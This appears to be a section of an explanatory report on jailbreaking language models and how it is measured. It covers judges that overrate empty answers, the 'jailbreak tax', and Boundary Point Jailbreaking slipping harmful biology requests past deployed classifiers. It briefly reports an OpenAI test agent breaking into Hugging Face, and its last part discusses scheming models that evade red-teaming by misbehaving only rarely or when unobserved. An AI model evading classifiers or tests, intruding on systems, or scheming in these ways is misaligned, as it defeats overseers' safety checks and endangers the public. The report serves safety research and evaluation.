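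Anyone who knew the research on images had good reason to expect trouble. By February 2018, Athalye and colleagues had shown that most recent defences only made their failures harder to detect. In 2020, Carlini's *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* found the same flaw in newer defences, despite long arguments in the papers that they did not have it. His talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence published at a leading security conference. Carlini changed one character in the attack so that it moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered pictures.

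AI safety researchers had also heard the warning before automated suffix attacks existed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* stated in March 2023 that all contemporary machine learning systems were vulnerable. Critics of Redwood called its failure unsurprising after almost a decade of failed defences. A defender of the project replied that judging research this way would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on.

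The image results left some doubt, however. Adversarial training was one of the few defences that survived Athalye's tests, so it was reasonable to expect partial protection, and R2D2 provided roughly that against the attack it had trained on. Automated attacks on text were also still failing in June 2023.

Rando and colleagues describe why refusing might also have been easier than classifying pictures. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat, whereas a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They answer that dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Davies recalls another hope, that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. He has seen in competition results that more capable models tended to be more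 robust, but he attributes the improvement mainly to effort and investment.

By 2018, researchers could have foreseen that attackers would get past trained refusals and that weak tests would hide the failure. The image results were a poorer guide to layered systems. Detectors for altered images had also failed against new attacks, but the best classifiers for chat assistants have so far taken much more effort to beat.

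### Judges that counted empty answers

Attackers exaggerated their results too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had shown the beginning of what looked like bomb instructions, but the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

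To find out how far automatic judges exaggerated, the researchers had five people score 1,361 answers for how much they would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the median score as the reference and compared it with each judge's score:

| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| Search for the usual wording of refusals | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 |
| Judge used by the PAIR attack | +0.15 |
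| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

An answer that complies but gives no usable information therefore scores zero, just as a refusal does.

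With this stricter judge, most of the 37 jailbreaks tested scored far below what their inventors had reported. No single jailbreak averaged more than about 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 70B. But when Souly and colleagues picked the best jailbreak for each request, the averages rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. These averages are probably a little high, because picking the best of 37 scores also selects some that the judge set too high by mistake. Even so, lenient judges had overstated how well individual attacks worked but had not much overstated how vulnerable the models were to an attacker who could try them all.

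The choice of judge still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set contained 330 answers that were not outright refusals, of which 73 were real successes. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of these answers correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were successes. These and its other scores imply that it flagged about 85 answers, including 30 failures, and missed 18 successes. The mistakes partly cancelled out, so it would have reported a success rate of 26% instead of the true 22%. A judge's overall success rate can therefore be nearly right even when its individual errors mislead researchers about which attacks work.

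JADES, a judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, ranked first on both sets, though its own developers made one of them. StrongREJECT and HarmBench also did well.

Newer models make a crude judge even less reliable. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that some models now appear to comply but leave out the harmful part. When asked about explosives, such a model may list licensed pyrotechnicians and add safety advice. A judge that checks only for an agreeable opening would count this as a jailbreak.

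### Whether a jailbroken model gives good answers

An answer can be detailed and convincing but wrong, and few judges know enough about weapons to notice. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the tax is

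$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

A model that falls from 90% to 72% has paid a tax of 20%.

Claude 3.5 Haiku already had its own refusal training, so the researchers reworded school math problems to involve bombs and other dangerous things. The rewording might have confused the model, so they also wrote matching versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems Claude solved in that form.

The tax varied greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Methods that rewrite the request, such as PAIR and TAP, reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking reduced it very little. So for a time, developers could hope that even successful attackers would often get poor help.

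That hope has faded. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

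The most worrying result came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that uses only black-box access to search for text that gets a request past a classifier when placed before it. On the three Claude models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, the method got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. This limits the claim that layers of defense make attacks costly, because a well-resourced attacker can get past a deployed classifier and still receive good answers.

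However, the questions were multiple choice, and performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. In an early test on a task that required the model to act over several steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still substantially reduce performance on long projects, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this when they argue that a model is safe.

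### A problem that is hard to define

Rando and colleagues think flawed measurement is part of a larger difficulty. In their view, research on attacks and defences progressed slowly even when it dealt with small changes to images, and it has since moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and some attacks are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied.

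They describe several ways in which a test can then go wrong. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the two models make the same mistakes. A company may change a closed model without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat an attack or tell which version resisted it. Strong attacks on text are also hard to find automatically, so defenders have often trained and tested against attacks they already knew. Many original papers on defences therefore used weak attacks partly out of carelessness and partly because better ones took a lot of skilled work.

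Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to understand robustness scientifically. For scientific work, they suggest narrower, exactly defined problems, such as image attacks that can change each pixel only by a small amount.

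Their claim that the best attacks came from human experts and could not be found by optimisation is now dated, because trained attackers, AI agents and Boundary Point Jailbreaking have shown how much automated searches can do. Their point about definitions still holds, and it makes small differences between success rates hard to interpret. But it does not justify the claim that refusals alone are enough, because a model that gives detailed weapons instructions has clearly failed, even without an exact definition of harm.

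### Why Adam Gleave became more optimistic

Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage. In his 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

Gleave's main reason is that an attacker must repeatedly get past several different obstacles, including the model's training, separate monitors and account bans. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs the model to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting the attack in the conversation or the model's reasoning, whereas someone attacking an image classifier only has to change one label. He finds that a jailbroken model often still mentions the harmful aim in its chain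 of thought, where a monitor can read it. Developers can also block some harmless requests to leave a margin of safety.

He also compares jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws. FAR.AI needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected systems, and an attacker risks revealing one by using it widely. The developer can then retrain a classifier, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the main model.

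Gleave's optimism has limits. He thinks that expert attackers with enough resources can still succeed, that account bans are easy to evade, and that probes may fail when the model does because they depend on the same activations. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. He is most pessimistic about knowledge that is useful for both attack and defence. He said OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate how one of its test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, because closed models refused to help.

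In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper still described the safeguards on leading models as "not robust". This is consistent with Gleave's optimism, which is about how hard attacks are rather than whether they are possible. His change of mind is worth taking seriously because he was a sceptic for so long, but his forecast depends on developers using all these layers, and the Boundary Point Jailbreaking results show that at least one important layer can fail almost completely.

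### Failures that a model might hide

Redwood Research's original concern was a system that might cause a catastrophe without any hostile user. Its *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by Buck Shlegeris, considers a scheming model, one that deliberately tries to defeat its developers' safety measures. Developers could search for inputs that make a model misbehave and deploy it only if they find nothing alarming. Shlegeris thinks this search might expose a scheming model, but finding nothing alarming would be weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

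He expresses the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor *F*, which is how many times likelier the test result is if the model is not scheming than if it is. After a clean result,

$$\text{new odds of scheming}=\frac{\text{old odds of scheming}}{F}.$$

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 4. Shlegeris wants evidence that would divide those odds by about 20, reducing the suspicion to about 1%. He thinks red-teaming might divide them by 2, which would leave the suspicion at 11%. Even a test that gave the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model would divide the odds by only 9.

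One reason is that a scheming model might misbehave only when it was sure it was not being tested. It could wait for a context of a million tokens containing research papers and experimental results that its developers could hardly have invented. It could also misbehave very rarely. Shlegeris suggests that developers might be able to test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will process in use, which means a million tests for a model that will process a billion inputs. A model that misbehaves on one input in ten million would then have a 90% chance of passing every test, and would misbehave about 100 times in use.

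In 2022, Redwood had used deliberate attacks and random samples to look for these two kinds of failure, but either strategy could get past such tests.

Searching harder for inputs that make a model misbehave does not solve the problem, because ordinary models are not robust either. A strong enough attack will probably make any model misbehave, and the developer would not know whether the attack had exposed a hidden aim or merely confused the model. After adversarial training, a test that finds no misbehaviour can be even less informative, because a scheming model might have learned to recognise artificial inputs and behave cautiously on them. Training might instead have removed the dangerous behaviour, but the developer could not tell from the test which had happened.

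The jailbreak results therefore apply only partly to scheming models. They show that a search for failures can miss many that a better search would find. But the main reason for optimism about jailbreaks is weaker for scheming models, because Gleave's argument relies partly on how hard it is to keep a reluctant model cooperating through a long task. A scheming model would need no persuading, so protection would depend on monitors and limits outside it. Shlegeris recommends that a responsible developer in a hurry do some red-teaming but put three times as much effort into other measures that limit the damage a scheming model could do.
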